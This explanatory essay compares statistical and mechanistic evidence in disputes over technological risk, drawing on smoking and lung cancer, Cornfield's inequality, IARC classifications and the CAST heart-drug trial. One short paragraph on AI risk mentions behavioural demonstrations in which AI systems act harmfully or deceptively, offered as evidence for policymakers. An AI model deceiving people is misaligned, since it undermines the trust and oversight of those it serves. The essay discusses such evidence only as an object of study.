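# Mechanism and statistics in disputes over technological risk, from tobacco to AI

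## What are the two kinds of evidence, and who has to be convinced?

When people suspect that a technology does harm, they can look for evidence in two ways. They can count cases to find out whether the harm is more common where the technology is used, or they can try to trace how the technology causes it. Scientists, companies and governments argued over both kinds of evidence in the disputes about smoking, leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change, and they are now doing so about artificial intelligence (AI).

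Smoking gives the plainest contrast. In 1951 researchers sent a questionnaire about smoking to Britain's doctors, and for the next fifty years they recorded what the doctors died of. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking*, give the lung cancer figures for the 34,439 men who took part, adjusted for age and for the year of the study:

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
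|---|---|
| Lifelong non-smokers | 16.9 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 |
| Current cigarette smokers, all | 249.0 |
| 1–14 a day | 130.6 |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 |

These figures don't show what smoke does inside a lung. Denissenko, Pao and colleagues (1996), in *Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*, tested a possible mechanism in the laboratory, without studying smokers or death rates. They treated human cells with the active form of a chemical from cigarette smoke and found that it bound to a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung cancers most often carry mutations.

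### Statistical evidence and its weak point

The doctors' table is statistical evidence. Such evidence shows that harm is more frequent where the suspected cause is present, but not what happens between the cause and the harm. Philosophers of medicine often call it difference-making evidence. Fiorentino and Dammann (2015), in *Evidence, illness, and causation*, prefer "exposure-outcome evidence", a clumsier term that describes it well.

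The usual summary of such data is the relative risk, which is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. For the doctors who smoked cigarettes, it is 249.0 divided by 16.9, or about 15. For those who smoked 25 or more a day, it is about 25.

A relative risk above 1 does not establish a cause. Suppose a factory employs 2,000 people, half of whom work with a resin, and some of the workforce develop a lung disease over twenty years.

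| | Ill | Not ill | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the resin | 90 | 910 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Did not | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |

The relative risk is 9% divided by 3%, which is 3, and the resin looks dangerous. But suppose also that the resin work happens in an open yard, the only place where the company allows smoking, so that smokers ask for jobs there. Of the 1,000 resin workers 800 smoke, against 200 of the others. Here are the same people again, divided by smoking:

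| | Worked with the resin | Did not | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 88 ill of 800 (11%) | 22 ill of 200 (11%) | 1 |
| Non-smokers | 2 ill of 200 (1%) | 8 ill of 800 (1%) | 1 |
| Everyone | 90 ill of 1,000 (9%) | 30 ill of 1,000 (3%) | 3 |

The resin makes no difference to the risk among either smokers or non-smokers. The whole threefold risk comes from smoking, which is a confounder here, meaning a third factor that influences both the suspected cause and the harm and so can produce a correlation between them. Smoking had to multiply the risk of disease elevenfold, and be four times as common in the yard as elsewhere, to produce a relative risk of only 3. A fifteenfold risk like the doctors' is much harder to explain by confounding.

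Real data have the same problem. British doctors who smoked also died more often of accidents and of cirrhosis of the liver, and Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, attributed much of this to heavier drinking and a readiness to take risks. Researchers can divide the data by drinking, as in the factory example, but only if they have asked about it. This study did not ask until 1978, which left 23 years of deaths to analyse. For cancer of the rectum, the link with smoking remained after adjustment for alcohol, though with 61 deaths it fell just short of statistical significance. Cause and effect can also run in reverse. Some of the doctors gave up smoking because they were already ill, which made those who continued look healthier by comparison than they should have.

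### Changing the cause

Researchers can guard against a confounder that nobody has thought of by changing the suspected cause and watching the effect. This gives intervention evidence, which may leave the steps between cause and effect unknown. If the factory had assigned jobs by tossing a coin, each group would have had about 500 smokers and therefore about 60 cases. The relative risk would have been near 1, even if nobody had suspected smoking. Randomised trials of medicines use random assignment for the same reason.

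Statistical comparisons do not require anyone to know how a medicine works. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), a philosophical study of how researchers decide what causes a disease, discusses the older case of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in nineteenth-century Vienna. Childbed fever was killing more women in a ward where medical students worked than in one where they did not. Semmelweis blamed the students' hands, and the gap between the wards narrowed once the students disinfected them. His explanation of the disease, that decaying animal matter corrupted the blood, was wrong.

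Researchers usually cannot run a controlled experiment on people with a suspected poison, because they may not assign anyone to breathe it in. Instead they study animals and cells, or people whose exposure stopped for reasons unrelated to the research. Doll and colleagues found that among British doctors born around 1920, those who gave up cigarettes at 50 halved the hazard from smoking, and those who gave up at 30 avoided nearly all of it. This resembles an intervention and is better evidence than a single snapshot of smokers and non-smokers, but the men chose for themselves whether to quit. Those who quit may have differed from those who didn't in diet, drinking or much else, and these differences could confound the comparison.

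### Tracing the steps

Mechanistic evidence is evidence of the steps by which a cause produces its effect. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of mechanism. The first is an arrangement of parts that regularly produces some result, as when a drug blocks an enzyme and the body makes less cholesterol. The second is a path through space and time, such as a molecule's route through the bloodstream from injection to breakdown. An explanation of a cancer with an environmental cause may need both, since something has to carry a harmful substance into the body and the body's defences against damage then have to fail.

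A believable story about the steps in a mechanism still needs evidence. Doctors once advised parents to lay babies on their fronts because they reasoned that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. Researchers eventually compared babies who slept in different positions and found that the advice had led to tens of thousands of cot deaths. Some critics conclude from such cases that medicine should disregard mechanisms altogether. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that in many of these cases nobody had examined the evidence for the mechanism, and that there was often little evidence beyond a compelling story. The reply is fair, but it is easier to make in hindsight, since the people giving the advice presumably thought they had a mechanism.

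### A scale, with most of the evidence in the middle

Most of the studies that mattered in the historical disputes fell somewhere between a bare table of rates and a full account of the pathway. Animal experiments are a good example. A researcher who applies tobacco tar to animals and counts tumours deliberately changes the suspected cause, which rules out most confounders, but may not observe any of the steps between tar and tumour. The result carries over to people only if human bodies work the same way in the relevant respects, which is itself a question about mechanism.

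A negative experimental result is just as hard to interpret. By 1964, ten studies had applied tobacco tars to the lungs and windpipes of animals, with negative or unclear results. An expert committee advising the US government still concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, infer that the lack of animal evidence did not prevent the committee from reaching this conclusion.

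A tracer study labels a substance, for example with an unusual isotope, and follows it from its source into the body. This can establish one step in the causal chain very firmly, but it doesn't show whether the substance does any damage once it gets there.

Autopsy studies are harder to classify. Pathologists who examined the airways of dead men found a higher proportion of abnormal cells in those who had smoked more. This is a correlation, much like the doctors' table. But it links smoking to a step on the way to cancer rather than to cancer itself, and under Parkkinen and colleagues' definitions, a study linking a cause to an intermediate step counts as mechanistic. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, distinguishes mechanistic evidence as a type of evidence from evidence that has a mechanism as its object. By that distinction, the autopsy studies are statistical evidence about a mechanism.

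Illari also asks how much evidence of a mechanism a causal claim requires. There is no natural point at which to stop looking for more detail. In February 2026, 62 years after the American committee's verdict, researchers were still working out where on human DNA the chemical from cigarette smoke binds. *Altered benzo[a]pyrene adduct formation in nucleosomes establishes distinct mutational patterns* (Morledge-Hampton, Lindberg and colleagues, 2026) reported that it attaches less readily where the DNA is wound around proteins. So it is seldom useful to ask whether the mechanism "was known" when a dispute ended. It is easier to establish which steps somebody had evidence for, and when.

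### Four audiences, three outcomes

The people who have to be convinced fall roughly into four groups: specialists, officials and legislators, courts, and the public. They do not all want to know the same thing.

Specialists mostly want to know whether anything else could explain the pattern. Many American specialists concluded early that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1957 a study group with members from the main cancer and heart organisations declared that the evidence established this "beyond a reasonable doubt", and in 1959 the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, called smoking the principal cause of the disease's rise. It can be difficult to establish afterwards exactly what persuaded specialists. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, by Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, observes that expert panels do take mechanisms into account,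 but often through their members' own judgement rather than a written assessment. The written record may therefore understate how much mechanisms counted.

Officials and legislators have to decide whether to act. In June 1961 four American health organisations wrote to President Kennedy asking for a commission on smoking and arguing that the harm was well enough established for the government to step in. Health officials in the administration hesitated. According to Parascandola and colleagues, they said that people still disagreed about how much lung cancer was due to smoking and how much of it a campaign against smoking would prevent. That may not have been their real reason, and campaigners suspected delay when the Surgeon General responded by ordering another review. But if the officials meant what they said, they were asking about amounts, which statistics bear on much more directly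 than an account of what smoke does to a cell.

A court hearing a claim for damages must usually answer a narrower question, whether a product injured one particular person. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* notes that epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, deal almost entirely in general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer" rather than claims such as "Jones's smoking caused Jones's cancer". Among the British doctors, if smoking accounts for the whole difference in lung cancer death rates between current smokers and non-smokers, about 93 in every 100 of the smokers' lung cancer deaths would not have happened at the non-smokers' rate, but nobody can tell from the rates which 93 those were.

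Members of the public are likely to care about their own risk and to judge it partly by the people they know. *Updating the Know Your Chances Website to Include Smoking Status*, an American analysis from 2023, puts a 60-year-old White man's chance of dying of lung cancer within ten years at 0.3% if he has never smoked and 3.8% if he smokes now. The relative risk is about 13, but about 96 in 100 of these smokers will not die of lung cancer in that time, so people who judge by the smokers they know could easily miss the danger.

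Evidence can convince one of these groups and not another, so scientific agreement, public belief and regulation need to be considered separately. Surgeon General Luther Terry deliberately kept scientific agreement apart from regulation when he set up the American committee on smoking. He chose its ten members from a list of about 150 scientists and physicians who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the industry, could all strike names from the list without giving a reason. The committee was to judge the nature and size of the hazard, but not to recommend policy. Its 1964 report could therefore settle much of the dispute among scientists while leaving all the policy decisions to the government. A government may also regulate before specialists agree if it thinks waiting is too dangerous.

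Evidence about AI risk can be internal or behavioural. Internal evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working. Behavioural demonstrations are tests or incidents in which an AI system does something harmful or deceptive. The question is whether sceptical policymakers would find internal evidence more persuasive than behavioural demonstrations. Since officials and legislators decide whether to regulate AI, evidence that satisfies specialists may not be enough.

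## Can a cause be established without knowing its mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally need both a correlation between the supposed cause and the effect and a mechanism that can account for the correlation. This became known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. If it is right, a company whose product is under suspicion can fairly ask for evidence of a mechanism before it accepts the blame.

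The thesis requires researchers to show that some mechanism exists, but they need not know its details. Here, to establish a causal claim means to be able to rely on it as evidence for further claims, which takes more than good reason to suspect a hazard or to take precautions against it. The word "normally" allows for odd cases, such as a death from lack of treatment, where the cause is an absence and no physical process can start from it.

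One of Russo and Williamson's two arguments concerns the limits of statistical inference. A correlation can come from chance, biased data collection or a confounder, and researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have thought of. If they could follow the factory's resin into the lung and watch it scar the tissue, they would have a reason to blame the resin even if they had missed a confounder.

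The other argument is that people use causal claims both to predict and to explain. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is predicting that stopping will make a difference, and that requires a correlation. If the doctor says that smoking caused the patient's cancer, that is an explanation, and Russo and Williamson think an explanation in medicine has to point to a real mechanism. On their view, anyone who establishes that smoking causes lung cancer must therefore have established both the correlation and the mechanism.

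They also deny that a mechanism is enough by itself to establish a cause, because a substance may cause harm by one route and prevent the same harm by another, so that it makes no difference overall. Philosophers call this masking, and only a correlation shows the net effect (Wilde and Parkkinen, 2019, *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*).

### Causes that people accepted without a mechanism

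The philosopher Jeremy Howick objects that doctors accepted many causal claims before anyone had established a mechanism. Howick's examples include aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Doctors also knew that soot caused scrotal cancer before they knew the role of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical also found in tobacco smoke.

Alex Broadbent points out in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* that the Turks knew for centuries that adding water to raki, a clear spirit, turns it cloudy, and they didn't need a chemical explanation to know it. He also sees a regress in the demand for mechanisms. Each mechanism consists of smaller causal steps, and if we can't accept a cause without its mechanism, each step needs a mechanism too. The search then either never ends or reaches a step that nobody can explain, and either way nobody could ever know that one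 thing causes another.

Russo and Williamson cite Semmelweis, whose colleagues did not accept the danger of contaminated hands until germ theory supplied a mechanism. Broadbent asks whether they mean this as a description of how doctors behaved or as a rule for how doctors should judge evidence. If it is only a description, the doctors may have been wrong. But the rule would imply that if nobody had ever discovered germs, doctors today would be right to dismiss Semmelweis's work, however much evidence had accumulated that disinfecting hands saved lives.

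Demanding a mechanism can also favour whatever mechanism people already believe in. Many nineteenth-century doctors thought that bad air spread disease, and this counted against John Snow, a London physician who had traced cholera to the water supply by going door to door. In a more recent case, the accepted mechanism was real, since stomach acid does cause ulcers. But researchers who proposed that bacteria often caused the excess acid met scepticism, because most experts thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. One of the discoverers, Barry Marshall, eventually drank a solution of the bacteria and developed gastritis.

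Williamson responds to cases like aspirin by arguing that a single study can supply both kinds of evidence. If enough good trials find a large effect, and researchers can rule out chance, bias and confounding, causation is the only explanation left and some mechanism must exist, even if nobody can describe it. This fits Illari's distinction between a type of evidence and what the evidence is about. Williamson adds that trials seldom meet these conditions without other evidence.

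The answer preserves the thesis but makes it much less useful in practice. If good statistics can show that a mechanism exists, nobody can use the thesis to insist on laboratory work when the statistics are already strong. The thesis then supports only a warning about weak statistics, which few of the critics would dispute.

### Is a plausible mechanism enough?

Donald Gillies, another philosopher of science, proposed a weaker version of the thesis, in which researchers have to establish the correlation but the mechanism need only be plausible. He had smoking in mind. By 1976, when Doll and Peto published twenty years of results on the British doctors, scientists knew that some chemicals cause cancer and that smoke carries many chemicals into the lungs. Nobody had confirmed the pathway, but Gillies thinks Doll and Peto were entitled to their conclusion.

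Gillies calls a mechanism plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested it directly. If "plausible" only meant "easy to imagine", the requirement would exclude almost nothing. The old advice to lay babies on their fronts might have passed even Gillies's test, which is one reason to require the correlation as well.

A trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001 shows what the weaker requirement can exclude. Leibovici took the records of patients who had been in an Israeli hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, randomly divided the patients into two groups, and in 2000 had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others, several years before the prayer. The trial was tongue-in-cheek, but it was randomized and its result was statistically significant. Most readers will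 still attribute the result to chance, and they are right to, because no known mechanism works backwards in time.

An implausible mechanism should count more heavily against a correlation when the theory it contradicts is well tested. Leibovici's result conflicts with nearly everything known about cause and effect. The doctors who dismissed Semmelweis also thought his claim was impossible, but they were relying on a poorly tested theory of disease.

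Michael Wilde argues that defenders of the thesis face a dilemma. If they keep the strong version, they have to deny that anyone had established the link between smoking and lung cancer by the 1960s or 1970s, which is hard to believe. If they adopt Gillies's version, which requires only a plausible mechanism, they can no longer use the argument from explanation. That argument holds that "smoking causes lung cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, and that anyone who establishes a claim also establishes what it implies. Establishing that smoking is a cause would therefore mean establishing that a mechanism exists, not just that one is plausible.

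Wilde's solution is that researchers need a correlation and a plausible mechanism to reach a causal conclusion. Once they have reached it, they know that a mechanism exists, because the conclusion implies it. Broadbent similarly holds that a causal claim implies that some mechanism is at work, but that people can have good reason to believe the claim before they find out which. That seems right, but it leaves the practical problem of how to tell when a correlation is strong enough.

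### Cornfield's inequality

Some eminent statisticians, including R. A. Fisher, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Fisher suggested that people might inherit both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to develop the disease. In 1959 the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues calculated how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a given relative risk. Their argument applies to any confounder, even an unidentified one.

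Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the trait accounts for all the extra lung cancer among smokers. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Let *a* be the rate of lung cancer among people with the trait and *b* the lower rate among people without it. Because smoking has no effect, *a* and *b* are the same for smokers and non-smokers.

The rate among smokers is an average of the two rates, weighted by how many smokers have the trait:

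*p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b* = *b* + *p*₁(*a* − *b*)

The rate among non-smokers is, in the same way, *b* + *p*₀(*a* − *b*). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the relative risk that researchers would observe:

*R* = [*b* + *p*₁(*a* − *b*)] / [*b* + *p*₀(*a* − *b*)]

If nobody without the trait ever gets lung cancer, *b* is zero and the fraction reduces to *p*₁/*p*₀. If some of them do, *b* is positive, and the formula adds the same amount to the top and the bottom of a fraction greater than 1. That always brings the fraction closer to 1, as 8/2 is 4 but 9/3 is only 3. So *R* can equal *p*₁/*p*₀ but never exceed it:

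*p*₁/*p*₀ ≥ *R*

A trait that explains a relative risk of *R* by itself must be at least *R* times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues used a relative risk of 9. If one non-smoker in five had the trait, at least 180% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. No trait found in more than one non-smoker in nine could explain that risk by itself.

Suppose the trait is rarer, so that only 5% of non-smokers have it, and that it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20. Then 87% of smokers must have it to produce a relative risk of 9. The formula also implies that the trait must multiply the risk by at least *R*, since *R* reaches *a*/*b* only if every smoker has the trait and no non-smoker does. In the factory example, smoking was common enough among the resin workers, and dangerous enough, to meet both conditions.

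The inequality means that anyone who blames a hidden trait for a ninefold risk has to suppose that the trait is both extremely dangerous and very closely tied to smoking. They can then reasonably be asked why nobody has noticed it. But the inequality deals only with confounding, not with wrong diagnoses or a badly chosen sample, and it rules out very little when the relative risk is small. A relative risk of 1.2 could come entirely from a factor that multiplies the risk by 5 and is present in 29% of the exposed and 20% of everyone else. Many ordinary habits differ that much between two groups of workers.

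### How much does a mechanism add?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a rough answer. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a chemical is correlated with a disease, and that the only possible explanations are that the chemical causes the disease or that some third factor leads to both exposure and disease. A laboratory then tests whether the chemical damages the relevant cells. The chance of finding damage is 80% if the chemical is the cause and 20% if it isn't, since many chemicals damage cells in a dish without causing the disease.

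The rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of those two chances. If the odds were even, finding damage raises them to 4 to 1, because 80% is four times 20%. The probability that the chemical is the cause rises from 50% to 80%. If the laboratory finds no damage, the ratio is 20% to 80%, and the probability drops to 20%.

An untested mechanism is much weaker evidence than a tested one. Imaginative scientists can think of a possible mechanism for nearly any chemical. If they would propose one for 90% of real causes and 80% of false ones, then hearing a proposal raises the probability that the chemical is a real cause from 50% to only 53%.

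| Probability of "cause" beforehand | After hearing an untested story | After finding cell damage | After looking and finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 80% | 20% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 96% |

In the second row, statistics have already made a common cause very unlikely, perhaps through an argument like Cornfield's. The same laboratory result therefore barely changes the conclusion, and a failed experiment barely weakens it. This may be why the disappointing experiments with tobacco tar did not sway the American committee. The example simplifies by treating the chances of each laboratory result as known. In a real dispute people argue about those chances too, and a sceptic can always say that the test would have come out the same way for a harmless chemical.

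### Drugs that fixed the wrong thing

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), an American study of heart drugs in the late 1980s, is a well-known warning against relying on a mechanism alone. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that these drugs would prevent sudden deaths and prescribed them widely.

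The trial's design favored the theory, because the researchers tried the drugs on each patient before assigning groups and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. They then gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 patients a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients (8.3%) had died on the drugs and 26 (3.5%) on the placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the risk of death.

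The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors expected, but in some patients they also seem to have provoked fatal disturbances of rhythm. This is worse than masking, because the harm more than cancelled any benefit from suppressing the extra beats. Prescribing doctors could hardly have noticed, because their patients were already at risk of sudden death and there was no way to tell when the drug had caused one.

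A defender of mechanistic evidence can reply that doctors never established the whole mechanism. They had good evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but only a correlation between extra beats and death. The beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. Parkkinen and colleagues make the same reply about sleeping babies, and the reply depends equally on hindsight in both cases.

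Ignoring a mechanism can also do harm. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood, and in the 1970s and 1980s doctors began to treat them with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Early studies without random assignment suggested that survival rose from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. The philosopher John Worrall argues that the trials were unnecessary, since doctors understood how the machine worked and the apparent benefit was huge. The heart drugs, by contrast, had a record before their trial of reducing extra beats but not of saving lives.

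### How IARC combines the evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether particular substances cause cancer. Under its rules (IARC 2019), a panel separately grades studies of cancer in humans, studies in animals and mechanistic evidence, then combines the grades. Human evidence is "sufficient" if the panel has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" if a causal interpretation is credible but the panel could not rule those out.

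For mechanisms, the panel checks a list of ten characteristics that known carcinogens often have, such as damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation or suppressing the immune system. The list spares panels from having to agree on one complete pathway. Panels give most weight to findings in people who have been exposed, then to findings in human cells, and least to other laboratory systems. These are some of the main combinations:

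| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not needed | Not needed | Group 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | Group 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only outside exposed humans, or weaker | Group 2A: probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A: probably carcinogenic |
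| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other laboratory systems, or weaker | Group 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | Group 3: not classifiable |

The first row conflicts with a simple reading of the Russo–Williamson thesis, because good enough human studies make a mechanism unnecessary. Processed meat is in Group 1 on that basis. Mechanistic evidence alone cannot put a substance in Group 1, since the second row also requires sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. For the lower groups, strong evidence that a substance has the characteristics of a carcinogen is enough for Group 2B, and strong mechanistic reasons for grouping it with known or probable carcinogens can put it in Group 2A without any animal studies.

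Two decisions from 2024 show how the rules work. IARC (2024) put acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, in Group 1 because studies of people had shown that it causes lung cancer. It put talc in Group 2A because the human evidence on ovarian cancer was limited and, although the animal evidence was sufficient and the mechanistic evidence strong, the mechanistic evidence came from human cells and laboratory systems rather than exposed people.

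IARC raised its classification of ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and factories use to sterilise medical equipment, because of evidence about the gas's mechanism. In 1987 IARC classified it in Group 2A, with limited human evidence. IARC's *Ethylene Oxide* (1994) moved it to Group 1, although the human evidence was still limited. In the largest study of sterilisation workers, deaths from cancers of the blood and lymphatic system were only slightly above normal, although they rose with exposure. The estimated relative risk was 1.2 for someone exposed to one part per million throughout a 45-year working life. At that level, Cornfield's inequality rules out only very weak confounders.

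The biological evidence from workers was much clearer. Ethylene oxide reacts directly with DNA and proteins. In exposed workers' blood cells, 11 of 14 studies had found broken or rearranged chromosomes, and 20 of 23 had found another sign of chromosome damage. The amount of the chemical bound to workers' haemoglobin rose with the dose, and the gas caused cancers in rats and mice. By the time of a further review in 2012, researchers had also found mutations in a gene called K-Ras in all 23 lung tumours examined from exposed mice, compared with 27 of 108 lung tumours that had arisen without the gas. The human evidence was still limited, but the review kept the gas in Group 1, and IARC's *Ethylene oxide* states that the panel "relied heavily" on the mechanism.

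A rule change also helped. According to Wilde and Parkkinen, IARC began in 1991 to let strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans make up for weak human cancer data. The upgrade therefore reflects a decision about what should count as proof, as well as new findings. The studies of workers' chromosomes also compared exposed and unexposed people, so they could be confounded too. They were more convincing than the cancer figures partly because chromosome damage appears sooner and in far more people than cancer does, and partly because the animal and laboratory results agreed with them.

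Evidence about mechanism can also lower a classification, as it did for the artificial sweetener saccharin. Sodium saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats, and IARC had classed it as possibly carcinogenic. By the late 1990s researchers had worked out why the tumours appear. High doses cause a solid containing calcium phosphate to form in the rats' urine. The solid injures the bladder lining, and the repeated cell growth that repairs it leads to tumours. The solid forms only in urine with a particular combination of acidity, protein, calcium phosphate and overall concentration, which appears to be unique to rats. IARC's *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999) concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans and moved saccharin to Group 3.

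Nobody had shown that the rat experiments were wrong, and the panel still graded the animal evidence as sufficient. Because of the mechanism, however, it did not apply the result to people. The American government followed soon afterwards. Salon's *Feds drop saccharin from the list of cancer-causing chemicals* (2000) reported that the government had removed saccharin from a list of carcinogens on which it had appeared since 1981, and that an official gave the difference between rat and human urine as the reason. Mechanistic evidence can help opponents of regulation as much as supporters.

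Benzo[a]pyrene is a harder case for the thesis. IARC put it in Group 1 although human studies had not established a correlation between the chemical itself and cancer. People are usually exposed to it in mixtures such as smoke and coal tar, which makes its own effect difficult to isolate. Wilde and Parkkinen argue that the thesis still holds because benzo[a]pyrene causes tumours in many species, including mice, monkeys and ducks, and knowledge of the mechanism lets scientists infer that the correlation also holds in humans. This is a reasonable account of what the panel did, but it shows how flexible the thesis has become if animal correlations can replace human ones and strong human statistics can replace evidence of a mechanism.

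Applying the rules still requires judgement. Williamson (2019), in *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity*, uses a 2018 evaluation of styrene, an ingredient of many plastics, to argue that the way IARC applied its principles can lead to inconsistency. Panels may also depart from the table in exceptional cases if they explain why.

### How much proof does an action need?

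IARC groups substances by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, although tobacco smoke is more dangerous. An official who knows a substance's group still has to decide what to do about it.

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had worked with Doll on the early smoking studies, took up this problem in a lecture in 1965. The lecture is famous for a list of nine things to consider before calling a correlation causal:

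- the strength of the correlation
- whether different studies agree
- whether the exposure goes with one particular disease
- whether the exposure came first
- whether more exposure brings more disease
- whether a causal link is biologically plausible
- whether it fits what scientists already know about the disease
- whether experiments support it
- whether similar causes have similar effects

Hill thought that none of these alone could prove or disprove a cause, and he did not mean them as a checklist, although textbooks often call them "Hill's criteria".

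Hill was especially cautious about mechanisms. Biological plausibility was helpful, but it was "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. Hill recalled a nineteenth-century writer who did not know that body lice carry typhus. To mock careless reasoning from statistics, the writer gave the supposedly ridiculous example of a traveller who caught typhus on an emigrant ship and blamed it on vermin from the sick passengers.

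Hill ended the lecture by arguing that the evidence people require should depend on what they propose to do. This part gets less attention than the list, but it matters more to policymakers. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion were wrong. Fair evidence might be enough to act on a probable hazard at work. But Hill wanted very strong evidence before a government made people burn a fuel at home that they disliked, or stop smoking the cigarettes and eating the fats and sugar they enjoyed.

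A government could meet Hill's higher standard with better statistics, since Hill did not say that the stronger evidence had to be mechanistic. For a large risk like that of smoking, this may well be the quicker way. Hill also rejected incomplete knowledge as an excuse for delay, saying that all scientific work is incomplete and that this does not give anyone the freedom to ignore what is already known.

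## What settled the dispute over smoking and lung cancer?

By the late 1950s most specialists accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Population studies did the most to convince them, although pathologists and chemists had already traced some of the steps from smoke to cancer. It was 1996 before researchers showed how a chemical in smoke damages a particular gene in lung cells. American cigarette companies stopped denying the link soon afterwards, and some have suggested that the discovery of this mechanism ended the denial.

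### The hospital studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise, but in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) doubted that it explained all of it, partly because deaths had risen as fast in the countryside as in the cities with the best hospitals. The main suspected causes were tobacco and dirty air from car exhausts, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires. Half a century later, Doll testified in a smoker's lawsuit (*McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd*, Scottish Court of Session, 2005) that at the outset he would have guessed that cars and road tar were to blame.

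Doll and Hill ran a case-control study, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age and usually in the same hospital. These are the figures for men:

| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
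|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Smokers of 25 or more a day | 168 | 84 |

There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the cancer patients and only 23 among the others, a difference that is easy to miss because nearly all the men smoked. The first number is 14 times the second, which for a rare disease means that smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to develop it. This estimate depends heavily on the two non-smokers with lung cancer, and a third would have cut it to about 9. It is still close to the fifteenfold risk that the study of British doctors eventually found.

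In the same year, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar study of 605 American men with lung cancer. Only 1.3% were non-smokers, against an estimated 14.6% of comparable hospital patients, and 51.2% had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, against 19.1% of those patients. Wynder and Graham thought smoking might be a cause. Doll and Hill went further and called it an important factor in producing the disease.

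Few of their colleagues agreed that smoking caused lung cancer, and Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of cancer researchers, physicians and other scientists to accept the conclusion, according to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005). One reason was that many doctors did not yet regard statistics as a proper way to explain a disease. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the smoking question in Britain, gives this as the reason an earlier study by Ernest Kennaway, which also pointed to cigarettes, had little influence.

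Joseph Berkson, a leading American medical statistician, suggested that smokers with lung cancer might be more likely to enter hospital than non-smokers with the disease. Smokers would then be overrepresented among lung cancer patients in hospital even if smoking were harmless. Representatives of the British tobacco industry told Hill that people's accounts of their smoking were too unreliable to use. Hill answered that unreliable accounts would hide a real difference between the groups, not create a false one. This is true of random mistakes, but not if cancer patients tended to exaggerate how much they smoked. The industry's representatives also blamed air pollution. Hill told them to prove it, because he and Doll had tried to and failed.

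### Asking first and counting deaths afterwards

Doll and Hill could answer Berkson, and the worry about memory, with a cohort study, which meant asking healthy people how much they smoked and waiting to see who died. Doll said that Hill had taught him to try to disprove his own work, and that they followed non-smokers and heavy smokers among British doctors to see if they could disprove the link. According to *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*, a much later study of the same men, Doll and Hill wrote to 59,600 doctors in 1951 and two-thirds replied.

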